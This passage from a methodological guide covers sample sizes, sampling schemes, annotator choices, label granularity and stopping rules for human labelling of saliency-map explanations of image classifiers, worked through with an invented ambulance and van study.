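| 5 | 292 | 372 | 73 | 93 |
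| 60 | 437 | 534 | 109 | 134 |
| 1,265 | 613 | 727 | 153 | 182 |

Cohen's tables give figures for one test and for five tests. The figures for the 60 concepts in the invented ambulance and van study and the 1,265 queries in Soilis's pedestrian study use the same formula with a stricter significance threshold. Running 1,265 tests requires only about three times as many pictures as running one. Nobody knows the number of concepts before labelling starts, but a rough guess is enough. If the guess is 60 and the number turns out to be 120, the minimum for a V of 0.2 at 80% power rises by about 40 pictures.

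Correcting the threshold without adding pictures makes weaker concepts much harder to detect, though. With 300 pictures and 1,265 tests, the correction lowers the power to detect a V of 0.2 from 93% to 26%. The power to detect strong concepts, with a V of 0.4, stays above 99%.

For a list of mechanisms, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is usually the better choice. It keeps the expected share of false entries below a chosen level, such as 5%. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is below $0.05 \times i/m$, where $i$ is its position, and keeps it and everything before it. If 50 of 1,265 queries pass, the effective threshold is about 0.2%, and detecting a V of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 387 pictures instead of the 613 needed with Bonferroni. An auditor who will act on each result separately has more reason to prefer Bonferroni, which limits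 the chance of even one false alarm.

Neither correction helps if an association is real but has nothing to do with what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing the trained network with a copy whose weights have been randomised. This would mean labelling a second set of saliency maps, so the researcher should budget for both sets from the start.

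### Many classes and small counts

In Cohen's tables, detecting a V of 0.2 at 80% power takes 196 pictures with two classes, 391 with ten and 562 with 25. The total grows more slowly than the number of classes, so the number of pictures per class falls from 98 with two classes to 39 with ten and about 22 with 25.

These numbers are too optimistic for concepts that belong to one class. With ten equally common classes, such a concept has a V of 0.2 if it appears in about 4.4% of its class. Among 39 pictures of the class, it would appear fewer than two times on average, and there is a 17% chance that it would not appear at all. Two sightings would be enough to pass the chi-square test, but the chance of getting two or more is only 52%, well short of the intended 80%. A pass would also be weak evidence, because two sightings of an unrelated concept would fall in the same class about one time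 in ten, twice as often as a 5% test should allow.

The chi-square test relies on an approximation that fails when expected counts are small. Cohen warns that the small sample sizes in the tables do not justify using the test in such cases. A common textbook rule is an expected count of at least five in every cell. The average combination in the Delft tasks was so rare that, with two classes, even 300 pictures would give an expected count of at most about 4.7 per class.

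The problem therefore also affects small studies with two classes. In the invented study of 200 pictures, a concept that occurs in four ambulances and no vans is just significant at the 5% level in a chi-square test. But the exact probability that all four sightings would fall in one class by chance, whichever class it is, is 12%. That probability drops below 5% only when there are at least six sightings, all in one class. Fisher's exact test avoids the error by working directly from the possible arrangements of the counts.

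With many classes, it is safer to set the minimum per class and multiply by the number of classes. Ten classes with 74 pictures each make 740, and with 299 each they make 2,990. The 95% still applies to each class separately. If all ten classes had a shortcut in 1% of their pictures, 299 pictures per class would give only about a 60% chance of seeing all ten shortcuts. Raising that to 95% would take 525 pictures per class. A researcher who cannot label that many can restrict the study to the few classes where a mistake would do the most harm.

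### Minimum sizes for the ambulance and van study

Whether the invented study's 200 pictures are enough depends on the target its researchers wrote down:

| Target | Minimum number of pictures |
|---|---|
| Test five named concepts, V of 0.2 or more, 90% power, Bonferroni | 372 |
| List mechanisms among about 60 concepts, V of 0.4 or more, 90% power, Bonferroni | 134 |
| The same list, V of 0.2 or more | 534 |
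| See a shortcut in 4% of either class at least once, 95% chance per class | 148 |
| See a shortcut in 1% of either class at least once, 95% chance per class | 598 |

With 200 images, the researchers can list the strong mechanisms and have a good chance of seeing a shortcut that affects 4% of a class, but only a 63% chance of seeing one that affects 1%. An auditor testing five hypotheses would have about 60% power to detect an effect of V = 0.2, which is too low to rule out that the model relies on the sky.

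These minima depend on guesses about frequencies and the number of concepts. The researchers can replace those guesses with estimates once labelling has begun, but the smallest effect that matters should stay fixed. If they raised it from 0.2 to 0.4 after seeing the first 200 pictures, they would meet their target without learning anything more about the model.

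## Choosing images, annotators and vocabulary for each round

The minimum sizes for the ambulance and van study assume random samples within each class and labels that mean the same thing in every round. Researchers decide which pictures to sample, who labels them and how specific the labels should be. These choices shape the saturation curve, the graph of a result against the number of labelled pictures, and can flatten it even if many concepts are still missing.

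### Four ways to draw the pictures

A sample can support estimates about the whole collection only if every image had a known, non-zero chance of selection. Three of the four common schemes meet this condition.

| Scheme | Pictures drawn | Estimates about all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any picture, with equal probability | Yes, directly |
| Class-balanced | Equal numbers from each class | Yes, after weighting by class size |
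| Highest activation | Those with the strongest response from the model | No |
| Importance | More of those likely to be informative, with known probabilities | Yes, after weighting by probability |

Random sampling is the simplest method, but it yields few images of rare classes. If a model calls 10% of a collection ambulances, 200 random pictures will include only about 20 of them. Balayn and colleagues avoided this by balancing each collection before sampling from it, for example using 3,000 vehicle pictures with equal numbers of ambulances and vans. This balances the true classes, but the table of concepts uses the predicted classes, which will be uneven if the model mistakes many vans for ambulances. Running the model on the whole collection takes little time, so a researcher can do that first and then draw equal numbers from each predicted class.

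Balancing also changes V. In the table of 100 invented pictures, the stripe appeared in 80% of predicted ambulances and 20% of predicted vans, which gave a V of 0.60. In a random sample with 10% ambulances, the same percentages give a V of 0.41. Someone who balances the first three rounds and then samples at random will see V drift downwards, even though neither the model nor the annotators have changed.

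Research on neurons, the small computing units inside a network, commonly samples the pictures with the highest activations, meaning those a neuron responds to most strongly. Crowd studies usually show people these pictures and ask whether a description such as "dog" fits them. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that such studies ignore weaker activations and never check whether the neuron responds to all the pictures that fit the description.

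The same problem would arise if annotators labelled only the 100 ambulances with the highest class scores. Those pictures probably look alike, so the annotators would soon run out of new words and the curve would flatten early. They would never see the ambulances that the model only just classified correctly, or the vans it only just misclassified as ambulances, where an unusual shortcut may show up. High-scoring pictures are still useful in a pilot, to collect a first vocabulary and test the instructions.

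Importance sampling selects informative pictures more often, then corrects the estimate for this. For example, suppose a program flags 500 of 10,000 ambulance pictures as likely to contain a watermark. Annotators label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged pictures and find 40 watermarks in the first group and one in the second. The raw share is 41 out of 200, or 20.5%, which is far too high for the whole collection. Scaling each result up to the size of its group gives an estimate of 200 watermarks among the flagged pictures and 95 among the other 9,500, or about 3% of the collection. The one watermark found in the unflagged group accounts for almost a third of that total, and the estimate would have been 2% if the annotators had missed it.

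### Importance sampling when the concept is known

The best measurements of how much importance sampling saves come from a later version of the neuron study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Its raters have an easier task than people who annotate explanations, since they are given a concept and tick the whole pictures that contain it. The researchers want to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the concept's presence across 50,000 pictures. This is the average of $\bar a_i \bar c_i$ over all pictures $i$, where $\bar a_i$ is the activation and $\bar c_i$ the concept's presence (1 or 0), each standardised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

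Pictures for which this product is close to zero contribute little to the average. The most efficient scheme therefore draws each picture with a probability proportional to $|\bar a_i \bar c_i|$. Nobody knows $c_i$ before the labelling, so the researchers substitute a guess from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. They then mix in some uniform sampling:

$$q(x) = 0.8\, q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\, p(x)$$

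Here $p$ is the uniform probability, and its 20% share gives every picture a chance of being chosen. Each label receives the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, which reduces the influence of pictures the scheme oversampled.

In simulations, this method needed about 13 times fewer pictures than random sampling for the same accuracy. The 2025 version reported a saving of about 30 times, so the exact factor is uncertain. The saving also depends heavily on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* groups 2,048 neurons by how well SigLIP detected their concepts and compares the average relative error in the correlation after 180 pictures. For the 1,059 neurons whose concepts SigLIP detected almost perfectly, importance sampling reduced the error from 68% to 9%. For the 217 whose concepts it detected little or no better than chance, the error went from 27.1% to 26.8%.

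The method therefore suits an auditor who has specific hypotheses about visible, ordinary things. A developer exploring a model can't request more images of a concept that nobody has named yet, and SigLIP may not recognise an unusual shortcut even if it has a name. If no model like SigLIP is available, the supplement suggests sampling images by the neuron's activation alone, which still clearly beat random sampling. For explanation annotation, the class score could replace the activation, but neither version of the study tests this.

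### Rare concepts and careless raters

The raters worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and about 23% of their answers were wrong. At that error rate, wrong ticks can outnumber correct ones when a concept is rare. If 20 of 1,000 pictures contain the concept, one rater would correctly tick about 15 and wrongly tick about 225. A majority vote of three raters who err independently lowers the error rate to about 13%, but still produces about 130 wrong ticks and 17 correct ones.

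*Beyond Top Activations* replaces the vote with Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior, the probability of the concept before anyone has looked at the picture. For an error rate of 23%, the calculation reduces to

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{0.77}{0.23}\right)^{\text{yes} - \text{no}}$$

With a prior of 5%, two yeses and one no raise the probability that the concept is present to only 15%, although a majority vote would record it as present. Three yeses raise it to 66%. The researchers keep these probabilities as labels instead of rounding them to 0 or 1. They can also use SigLIP's estimate as the prior for each picture, so that two yeses give a higher probability when that estimate is high.

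Bayes' rule cut the number of ratings needed per picture by a factor of about three. Combined with importance sampling, it cut the cost by a factor of about 40 in a simulation with 23% errors. The researchers also tested both techniques with real raters, using ten neurons with 600 pictures each and nine raters per picture, and the combination again worked best. That test treats ImageNet's labels as correct. According to the supplement, the labels are not always correct, and raters without specialist knowledge may favour simple descriptions over technical ones.

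Using SigLIP as the prior carries a further risk, because its outputs then affect the result. For one of the two networks in the main study, the best explanation method's average correlation was 0.10 when the prior was uniform and 0.25 when it came from SigLIP. That method also uses SigLIP to choose its explanations, so some of the increase may come from using the same model for both. With the uniform prior, the method's lead over the runner-up on this network was not statistically significant.

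Annotators who type their own words make different mistakes. They are much more likely to overlook a watermark than to report one that isn't there, so the 23% figure does not apply directly to explanation annotation.

### Crowd workers compared with trained annotators

Balayn and colleagues compared crowd workers with themselves, as trained annotators, on the fish task with background bias. Three Mechanical Turk workers from Britain or the United States labelled each picture. All workers had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 85%. Because workers in a pilot had varied in precision, the instructions encouraged workers to look up specialist terms.

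To compare the two groups, the researchers had a program match their words by numerical similarity, as in reconciliation. The trained annotators' significant concepts served as the reference:

| Detail of the reference labels | Precision | Recall | Mean absolute error in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarse | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

More than half of the crowd's concepts were scored as wrong at the finest level, but most of the concepts that seemed to be missing were there under other names. Workers had written "soup" or "liquid" where the reference had "sauce", and the program did not match them. They had also written "boy head", "man head" and "woman head" where the trained annotators always wrote "human head". The clustering step split these labels into two groups, one of which matched nothing in the reference and counted as an error.

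The same problem affects the coarse row, where recall is perfect because the crowd found every broad category, yet the error in V is more than twice as large as in the other rows. The researchers had merged only the trained annotators' words, so the reference had one concept, "lobster", with a V of 0.95, while the crowd's more specific concepts stayed separate and had lower values.

Balayn and colleagues conclude that the crowd's results are about as correct as their own, with only a few fine-grained concepts missing, such as corn next to a lobster. They may be right, but they base this on inspecting the mismatches and give no corrected scores. Asking people to judge which words match would settle the question. Until then, the scores in the table are probably too low by an unknown amount, so the precision of 0.48 is not a reliable estimate of how often crowd workers are wrong.

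Some crowd workers also knew things the trained annotators did not, and named species of fish such as carp and muskellunge. Few workers covered the whole marked area, but different workers noticed different things, which made up for it.

### How fine labels delay saturation

Balayn and colleagues tested three levels of detail on the trained annotators' labels. At the coarse level, every part of the animal is labelled "lobster", "shark" or "tench", and everything else is "background". The medium level separates claws from bodies and sorts the surroundings into broad groups such as "food". The fine level uses more specific labels, such as "rice" and "tomato".

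The coarse labels correctly showed that the model relied partly on the background, but not which part, so a developer would not know which pictures to replace. Medium labels revealed the blue water behind the sharks. Fine labels also showed that the face was the part of the human body most strongly associated with tench. Balayn and colleagues consider medium labels sufficient for checking a model's general behaviour and recommend fine labels for correcting a bias. Grouping colours more or less finely made no difference to the interpretation.

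The level of detail also affects how soon the results settle. Take an invented task with two equally common classes, sharks and lobsters, and rounds of 20 pictures of each. Annotators mark a fin in 30% of the shark pictures, a dorsal fin in 24% and a caudal fin (the tail fin) in the other 6%. Lobster pictures contain no fins. The formulas for V, for detection and for power then give these approximate figures:

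| Label | V | Shark pictures for a 95% chance of one sighting | Pictures in all for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | 0.42 | 9 | 45 |
| Dorsal fin | 0.37 | 11 | 58 |
| Caudal fin | 0.18 | 49 | 254 |

With the single label "fin", annotators will almost certainly see the concept in the first round, and it will probably be significant by the end of the second. With two labels, the caudal fin may not appear until the third round or become significant until the seventh, even though the model and pictures are the same. Splitting the label also turns one strong concept, with a V above 0.4, into a moderate one and a weak one, so a researcher who ignores concepts below 0.2 would drop the caudal fin.

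Merging words has the opposite effect. It shortens the list, makes each remaining concept more common and leads to earlier saturation. It can also change the conclusion. In the biased fish task, the separate parts of the shark each had a V of about 0.65 or less, below the background's 0.74. When Balayn and colleagues combined the parts into one concept, the shark's V rose to 0.83, above the background's.

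However, merging concepts strengthens an association only if they point to the same class. In the original fish task, "shark fin" had a V of 0.69 and "tench fin" 0.67. The result for a merged "fin" would settle quickly but be less useful, because it would no longer distinguish sharks from tench.

### Agreement among five annotators

Different people choose different levels of detail even when they see the same pictures. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* tested this with five annotators and 691 pictures of 12 bird species. The researchers attached a small extra network to the classifier, which summarised its 4,096 internal features in five for each species. For every picture, they kept the features that together made up at least 90% of the evidence for its species. This produced 1,502 heatmaps, about two per picture. Each annotator saw all the heatmaps for a species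 at once and sorted them into groups. They could name the groups, move pictures between them or leave heatmaps unsorted.

On average, the heatmaps sorted by both annotators in a pair made up 79% of those sorted by at least one of them. To compare their groups, the researchers matched each group from one annotator with at most one group from the other, and 78% of the shared heatmaps fell into matched groups. When one annotator's group could match several of the other's, the figure rose to 91%. A looser matching rule can never lower the figure, but the size of the increase suggests that much of the disagreement was about how finely to divide the birds.

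The names support the same conclusion. Among the paired groups, the names were equivalent for only 57% of the heatmaps, counting "beak" and "nose" as equivalent. The figure was 98% if one name could cover part of the other, as with "open wing" and "wing", but this test is lenient because it also accepts "wing" and "wing and eye". The share of heatmaps with equivalent names also varied widely by species. It was 98% for red-winged blackbirds but only 35% for black-capped vireos.

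These figures may be higher than a study in rounds would achieve, because annotators who see every heatmap at once can revise their categories as they go, which is harder when the pictures arrive in batches. The researchers also told the annotators not to create a concept for just one or two pictures, and removed any small groups that remained. Excluding small groups makes agreement easier to measure, but it deletes the rare concepts and makes the list look complete too soon. In the invented ambulance and van study, the same rule would remove 20 of the 60 concepts.

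### More images or more annotators per image

A fixed budget can pay for many pictures with one rater each, or fewer pictures with several. In the 2025 version of the neuron study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that raters were wrong 13% of the time and chose 90 pictures with two raters each. In the 2026 version, they estimated an error rate of 23%, had about three times the budget per explanation, and chose 180 pictures with three raters each. According to the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*, fewer raters per picture work better on a small budget, and more raters per picture work better on a large one.

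Extra pictures and extra raters correct different errors. Extra pictures reduce chance variation between samples, which is the main problem in a small study, but they don't correct labelling mistakes. For the stripe with a true V of 0.60, if each answer is wrong 23% of the time, a single rater per picture gives a V of about 0.32 and a majority of three gives about 0.44. With one rater, more pictures would make the estimate more stable but leave it near 0.32, so the curve would saturate at the wrong value.

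If the aim is only to detect the association, one rating per picture still requires fewer ratings overall in this example. Using three raters per picture cuts the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 1.8 but triples the number of ratings per picture.

When annotators name concepts freely, their usual mistake is to omit one, so labelling more pictures is a better way to find rare concepts than assigning more annotators to each picture. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of pictures and an annotator notices it 80% of the time. If 300 pictures have one annotator each, the chance that someone names the concept is 91%. If 100 pictures have three annotators each, the chance falls to 63%, because the extra annotators can only find what the first one missed in those 100 pictures.

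That calculation assumes that annotators miss things at random. The best protection against annotators who consistently miss the same things is to use several annotators and assign pictures to them at random, so that a concept one person always misses looks rarer but still appears in the data. A reasonable default for an exploratory study is one annotator for most pictures and two or three for a random subset, perhaps a fifth, to measure agreement. Extra annotators make more sense for pictures that someone will present as evidence, or when there are no more pictures to label.

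### What to keep fixed and how to recode earlier rounds

A saturation curve compares rounds, so anything else that changes between rounds can look like a discovery or like saturation.

| Change between rounds | Likely effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Different class balance | V drifts |
| More annotators per picture | New concepts appear in a burst |
| Majority vote introduced | Rare concepts disappear |
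| Coarser words | The list stops growing |
| Different saliency settings | Annotators describe different areas |

Before the first round, researchers should choose the model, the saliency method, the sampling scheme, the instructions, the number of annotators per picture and the rule for keeping a word, then keep them unchanged. If they need several annotators, all of them should work in every round. Otherwise, researchers won't be able to tell whether new words come from a new annotator or from the new pictures.

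The vocabulary is harder to keep constant, because free naming is meant to bring in words that nobody expected. Researchers should therefore keep the annotators' original words and boxes in the data, and use a separate list to map each word to a label. When they revise that list, they apply the new version to every round and recompute the whole curve.

Researchers can easily merge labels from earlier rounds, which is why Balayn and colleagues asked their annotators for fine labels. If "dorsal fin" and "caudal fin" become "fin", a picture gets a 1 for "fin" if it had a 1 for either or both. Adding the two columns would wrongly give a 2 to pictures with both.

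Splitting a label is more work, because the word "fin" doesn't show which kind of fin the annotator saw. Someone has to go back to the earlier pictures, but only to those with a box around a fin. If that is too much work, the researchers can keep "fin" as the label for the saturation curve and report the two kinds separately only for the later rounds.

Automatic clustering can make it hard to tell whether annotators are still producing new concepts. Balayn and colleagues sorted the crowd's words into 125 clusters, a number they chose by checking how well the words fitted their clusters. If a researcher reruns such a program after each round, earlier words can move to a different cluster, and if the number of clusters is fixed, the list of concepts can't grow past it, whatever the annotators write. Researchers should add new words to the existing clusters or start new ones, and any full re-clustering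 should cover all rounds.

Merging a few synonyms can make a study look more complete even though no one has labelled another picture. Suppose that four of the 12 concepts seen only once in the ambulance and van study turn out to be other words for "flash light", such as "beacon" and "strobe". Merging them reduces the list from 60 concepts to 56, and the number seen once from 12 to eight. The person who decides on merges should not know the predicted classes or the current values of V, because they may be tempted to merge words in ways that strengthen a favoured mechanism.

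## Testing whether the top mechanisms have stabilised

Once the sampling and the vocabulary are fixed, a researcher can compare the ranking after one round with the ranking after the next. In the invented ambulance and van study, these were the five strongest mechanisms after the fourth and fifth rounds:

| Mechanism | V after 160 pictures | V after 200 pictures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
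| Stripe | 0.55 | 0.56 | +0.01 |
| Cross | 0.41 | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| Wheel | 0.33 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| Sky | 0.27 | 0.22 | −0.05 |

The same five mechanisms are at the top both times, and only the wheel and the cross have swapped places. The two results share 160 pictures, so they would look similar even if the ranking had not settled.

### Four ways to compare two rankings

Top-k overlap is the number of mechanisms that appear in the top k both times, here 5 of 5. It ignores order and strength, and it is sensitive to trivial changes at the cut-off. Suppose "mirror" is sixth, with a V of 0.20, and a slight increase moves it above "sky" in fifth place. The overlap would fall to 4 of 5, the same as if "light" had disappeared from the list.

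Kendall's tau looks at order. It takes every pair of mechanisms and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order and $D$ the number in opposite order. Five mechanisms form ten pairs, and only wheel and cross are reversed, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. With five mechanisms and no ties, tau moves in steps of 0.2, and a threshold of 0.9 would demand a perfect match. Tau would also be 0.8 if the light and the stripe had swapped, although a change at the very top usually matters more. It also requires the same mechanisms in both lists.

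Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, avoids both problems. As Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain, it computes the overlap at every depth of the two lists and gives the top more weight:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\, p^d$$

$A_d$ is the share of the first $d$ mechanisms that the lists have in common, and $p$, the persistence, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the weights decline. In the example, $A_d$ is 1 at every depth except the third, where it is 2/3. With $p$ = 0.7, and assuming that the lists continue to agree below fifth place, RBO is 0.95. If the lists instead differed only in the order of the light and the stripe, it would be 0.70. The researcher has to choose $p$, and a high value puts most of the weight on ranks nobody will read. With $p$ = 0.9, the first five depths carry only 41%.

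Unlike these measures, the mean absolute change in V takes the values of V into account. Here it is (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.05)/5 = 0.034. But it doesn't show whether the order changed, and an average can hide one large change, such as the cross's 0.06. It also depends on which concepts are included. Averaging over all 60 concepts in the study would mostly measure rare ones, whose V is low and hardly changes.

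| Measure | Example | If light and stripe had swapped instead | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 overlap | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Order and strength |
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.8 | Where the swap happened and how close the values were |
| RBO, $p$ = 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.70 | How close the values were |
| Mean change in V | 0.034 | Depends on the new values | Order, and large changes in one mechanism |

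Overlap and the largest single change in V are probably the most useful pair of measures for a study of the top mechanisms. Tau and RBO are worth adding only if the report will make claims about the order of those mechanisms.

### The noise in cumulative comparisons

If V were an ordinary average, the result after 200 pictures would be 80% of the old result plus 20% of the result from the 40 new pictures. The change between the two rounds would therefore be only a fifth of the difference between the new pictures and the old ones. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation for a single picture, the change has a standard deviation of

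$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{160}-\frac{1}{200}} \approx 0.035\,\sigma$$

while the standard error of the result itself after 200 pictures is $\sigma/\sqrt{200}$, or about $0.071\,\sigma$. The change is typically half as large as the remaining error.

V behaves much like an average in samples of this size. For fairly common concepts, its standard error at 200 pictures is roughly 0.05 to 0.07, so chance alone would produce changes of around 0.03 between these rounds. The observed mean change of 0.034 is consistent with this, but any of the five values could still be off by 0.06 or more.

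Smaller rounds make the problem worse. The ratio of the typical change to the remaining standard error is the square root of the number of new pictures divided by the number of old ones. With rounds of ten pictures, going from 190 to 200 would typically change the estimate by less than a quarter of its standard error. A researcher could therefore make almost any study look stable by checking it more often.

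The shared pictures conceal how much V differed in the last 40 pictures. If V behaved exactly like an average, the cross would have had a V of about 0.11 in those 40 alone, since 0.8 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.35. The sky would have had 0.02 and the wheel 0.48. Values from 40 pictures are very noisy, and there is roughly a one in five chance that noise alone would change at least one of five mechanisms as much as the cross changed. Still, it would be sensible to check the last round's labels to see whether the annotators were still marking crosses in the same way.

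### Comparing separate halves

A fairer test splits the 200 pictures at random into two sets of 100, with the same number from each predicted class, and ranks the mechanisms separately in each. Without shared pictures, the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1/100+1/100}$, or about $0.14\,\sigma$. That is four times the noise in the cumulative comparison. The halves might look like this:

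| Mechanism | V in half A | V in half B |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Stripe | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Wheel | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Cross | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Sky | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Mirror | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The top five mechanisms in halves A and B overlap in 4 of 5, with the mirror only in A's list and the sky only in B's. For the original five mechanisms, tau falls to 0.6 and the mean difference in V rises to 0.10. These invented differences are about as large as chance would produce. Half the mean difference, about 0.05, is a reasonable estimate of the typical error in V with all 200 pictures.

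A single split can make the ranking look more or less stable than it is by chance, so it is better to average over a hundred random splits. The average will still slightly understate the ranking's stability, because each half has only 100 pictures. Comparing the first 100 pictures with the last 100 can also expose a gradual change in how people label, which random splits would spread evenly over both halves.

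### Bootstrap probabilities for each mechanism

The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, estimates how much a result would vary if someone repeated the study with other pictures. For labelled explanations, it works as follows:

1. Draw 200 pictures at random from the 200 labelled ones, putting each back after drawing it. Some pictures will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Recompute V for every mechanism and note the top five.
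3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. For each mechanism, report the share of repetitions in which it made the top five.

If the study has equal numbers of pictures from each predicted class, the draws should keep those numbers equal. They should also keep each picture's whole row of labels intact, so that mechanisms that occur together, such as "stripe" and "stripe and window", stay together.

In the example, the light, stripe, wheel and cross would be in the top five in nearly every repetition. Fifth place is less certain. The sky (V = 0.22) would rank above the mirror (V = 0.20) in only about 60% of repetitions, assuming that the two occur independently within each class. If all other concepts have a V well below 0.20, the sky has about a 60% chance of being in the top five and the mirror about 40%. The order of the top four is also uncertain, since the light would rank above the stripe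 about 70% of the time and the wheel above the cross about 55%. So 200 pictures are enough to identify four of the top five mechanisms, but not to rank those four reliably.

These percentages still overstate the certainty of the ranking when mechanisms are nearly tied. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) explains that the bootstrap treats the gaps in the sample as real, including those that arose by chance. It gives the example of five quantities with identical true values, each of which should have an average rank of 3. If one of them came out a standard error too high in the original data, its average rank in the bootstrap would be 1.95.

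Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw fewer observations than the sample contains, which makes the results vary more and near-ties easier to recognise. They tested it by ranking 75 secondary schools in New South Wales by the share of exams in which pupils earned a credit. With the ordinary bootstrap, the schools' ranges averaged more than 14 places. When they drew only 35.5% as many exams as each school had, the ranges became 58% wider, and the widest covered 81% of all possible ranks.

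The 35.5% figure came from a formula for that particular ranking, so it does not carry over to labelled pictures. A simple precaution is to run the bootstrap twice, with 200 and with 100 pictures per draw, and trust only conclusions that hold in both. With 100 pictures per draw, the light would rank above the stripe about 65% of the time instead of 70%.

Hall and Miller also warn against always keeping rows together. They found that resampling each quantity separately can work better when there are many quantities with only weak links between them. That advice suits some genetic data more than a table of mechanisms, because combinations in the table share parts. Either way, the bootstrap resamples only existing labels, so it assigns zero probability to a concept nobody has seen yet.

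### The stabilizing-predictions rule from active learning

Explanation annotation has no established rule for how many stable rounds are enough. The closest well-tested rule comes from active learning, in which a program repeatedly trains a classifier and chooses which examples people should label next. The 2021 paper *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* divides stopping rules into those based on accuracy, on the classifier's confidence and on stability, and notes that most active learning stops when a fixed budget runs out.

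Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker (2014), in *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions*, a paper first presented in 2009, base their rule on stability. After every batch of labels, they train a new classifier and run it on a "stop set" of 2,000 randomly chosen examples that need no labels. They then measure how well its predictions agree with those of the previous classifier, using Cohen's kappa:

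$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters when one answer is very common. Two classifiers that each classify 95% of messages as harmless would agree on 90.5% of them by chance, so 98% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.79. Labelling stops when the average kappa over the last three pairs of classifiers reaches 0.99. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker use three pairs because two classifiers may happen to agree just before the next classifier changes.

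In tests on 11 collections of text, the rule stopped on average after 2,152 labels, while the full collections had 28,509. The F-measure, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, averaged 81.7 at the stopping point and 81.3 with all the labels. Some scores were lower at the stopping point than with all the labels. The largest drop was 1.9 points, in a task of recognising names of DNA in biology papers.

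They also varied the settings on one collection of spam:

| Setting | Labels at stopping | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa 0.97, three pairs | 224 | 90.9 |
| Kappa 0.99, three pairs | 326 | 94.6 |
| Kappa 0.995, three pairs | 364 | 96.0 |
| Kappa 0.99, one pair | 284 | 95.2 |
| Kappa 0.99, six pairs | 366 | 94.5 |

A stricter threshold generally improved the result, but waiting longer did not. This small test gives little support for waiting several rounds, although the argument for doing so is sensible.

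Bloodgood and Grothendieck (2015), in *Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions*, later proved that if kappa exceeds a threshold $T$, the F-measures of two consecutive classifiers on the stop set differ by at most $4(1-T)/T$. For a threshold of 0.99, that is about 4 points. The bound covers only one step, so a classifier could improve by one point in each of the next ten rounds and still satisfy it.

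The result most relevant to explanation annotation comes from *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (Kurlandski and Bloodgood, 2022), which tested the rule on five collections, with examples chosen either by active learning or at random. With active learning, the rule stopped after 8.5% of the labels on average, at an F-measure of 86.5, compared with 89.3 for all the labels. With random selection, it used 17.2% of the labels and reached only 80.4. In a collection of university web pages, it stopped at 78.1 when 98.0 was possible.

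A likely reason is that each random batch adds only a little information, so successive classifiers make similar predictions even when more labels would still improve them considerably. The cumulative ranking of mechanisms has the same weakness, and explanation annotation usually uses randomly chosen pictures.

Kurlandski and Bloodgood were responding to another team, who had found that the rule stopped too early on a private collection of documents. That team had compared predictions on the remaining unlabelled examples instead of a fixed stop set. Active learning removes the hard examples, so predictions on the remaining ones agree more easily. Kurlandski and Bloodgood confirmed that this makes the rule stop earlier, but only slightly on the public collections, at 7.7% of the labels instead of 8.5%. They could not obtain the private documents, so it remains unclear whether the choice of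 stop set explains the other team's result.

In *Hitting the Target*, an independent study, Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021) compared 13 stopping criteria, including this one, and argued that none is best for every application.

Researchers who label explanations can borrow the high threshold and the requirement of several stable rounds, but not the stop set. A classifier can make predictions about 2,000 unlabelled examples with almost no human effort, but someone has to look at the pictures to compute V for a concept. The check therefore has to use the labelled pictures, which is why researchers should also use separate halves or the bootstrap.

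A more recent rule tracks a number, as a rule for V would. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) estimates the probability that a system becomes unstable, and stops when the most recent estimates, such as the last three, are close enough together.

Without a rule, people tend to stop when they feel done. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), an annotator corrected a program's grammatical analysis of medieval Latin and stopped after nine rounds, based on a subjective judgement. The share of words that needed correction had levelled off after the fourth round. The paper recommends this share as a low-effort stopping signal for similar projects, although the annotator did not use it to decide when to stop.

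### A rule with k, tolerance and number of rounds

The following rule combines these ideas. Its settings are k = 5, a tolerance of 0.05 in V and three rounds of 40 pictures. After each round, researchers stop if all of these conditions hold:

1. The study has reached the minimum number of pictures that they set beforehand.
2. The V of every mechanism in the current top five is within 0.05 of its value after each of the three previous rounds.
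3. Each of these five mechanisms is in the top five in at least 80% of bootstrap repetitions.

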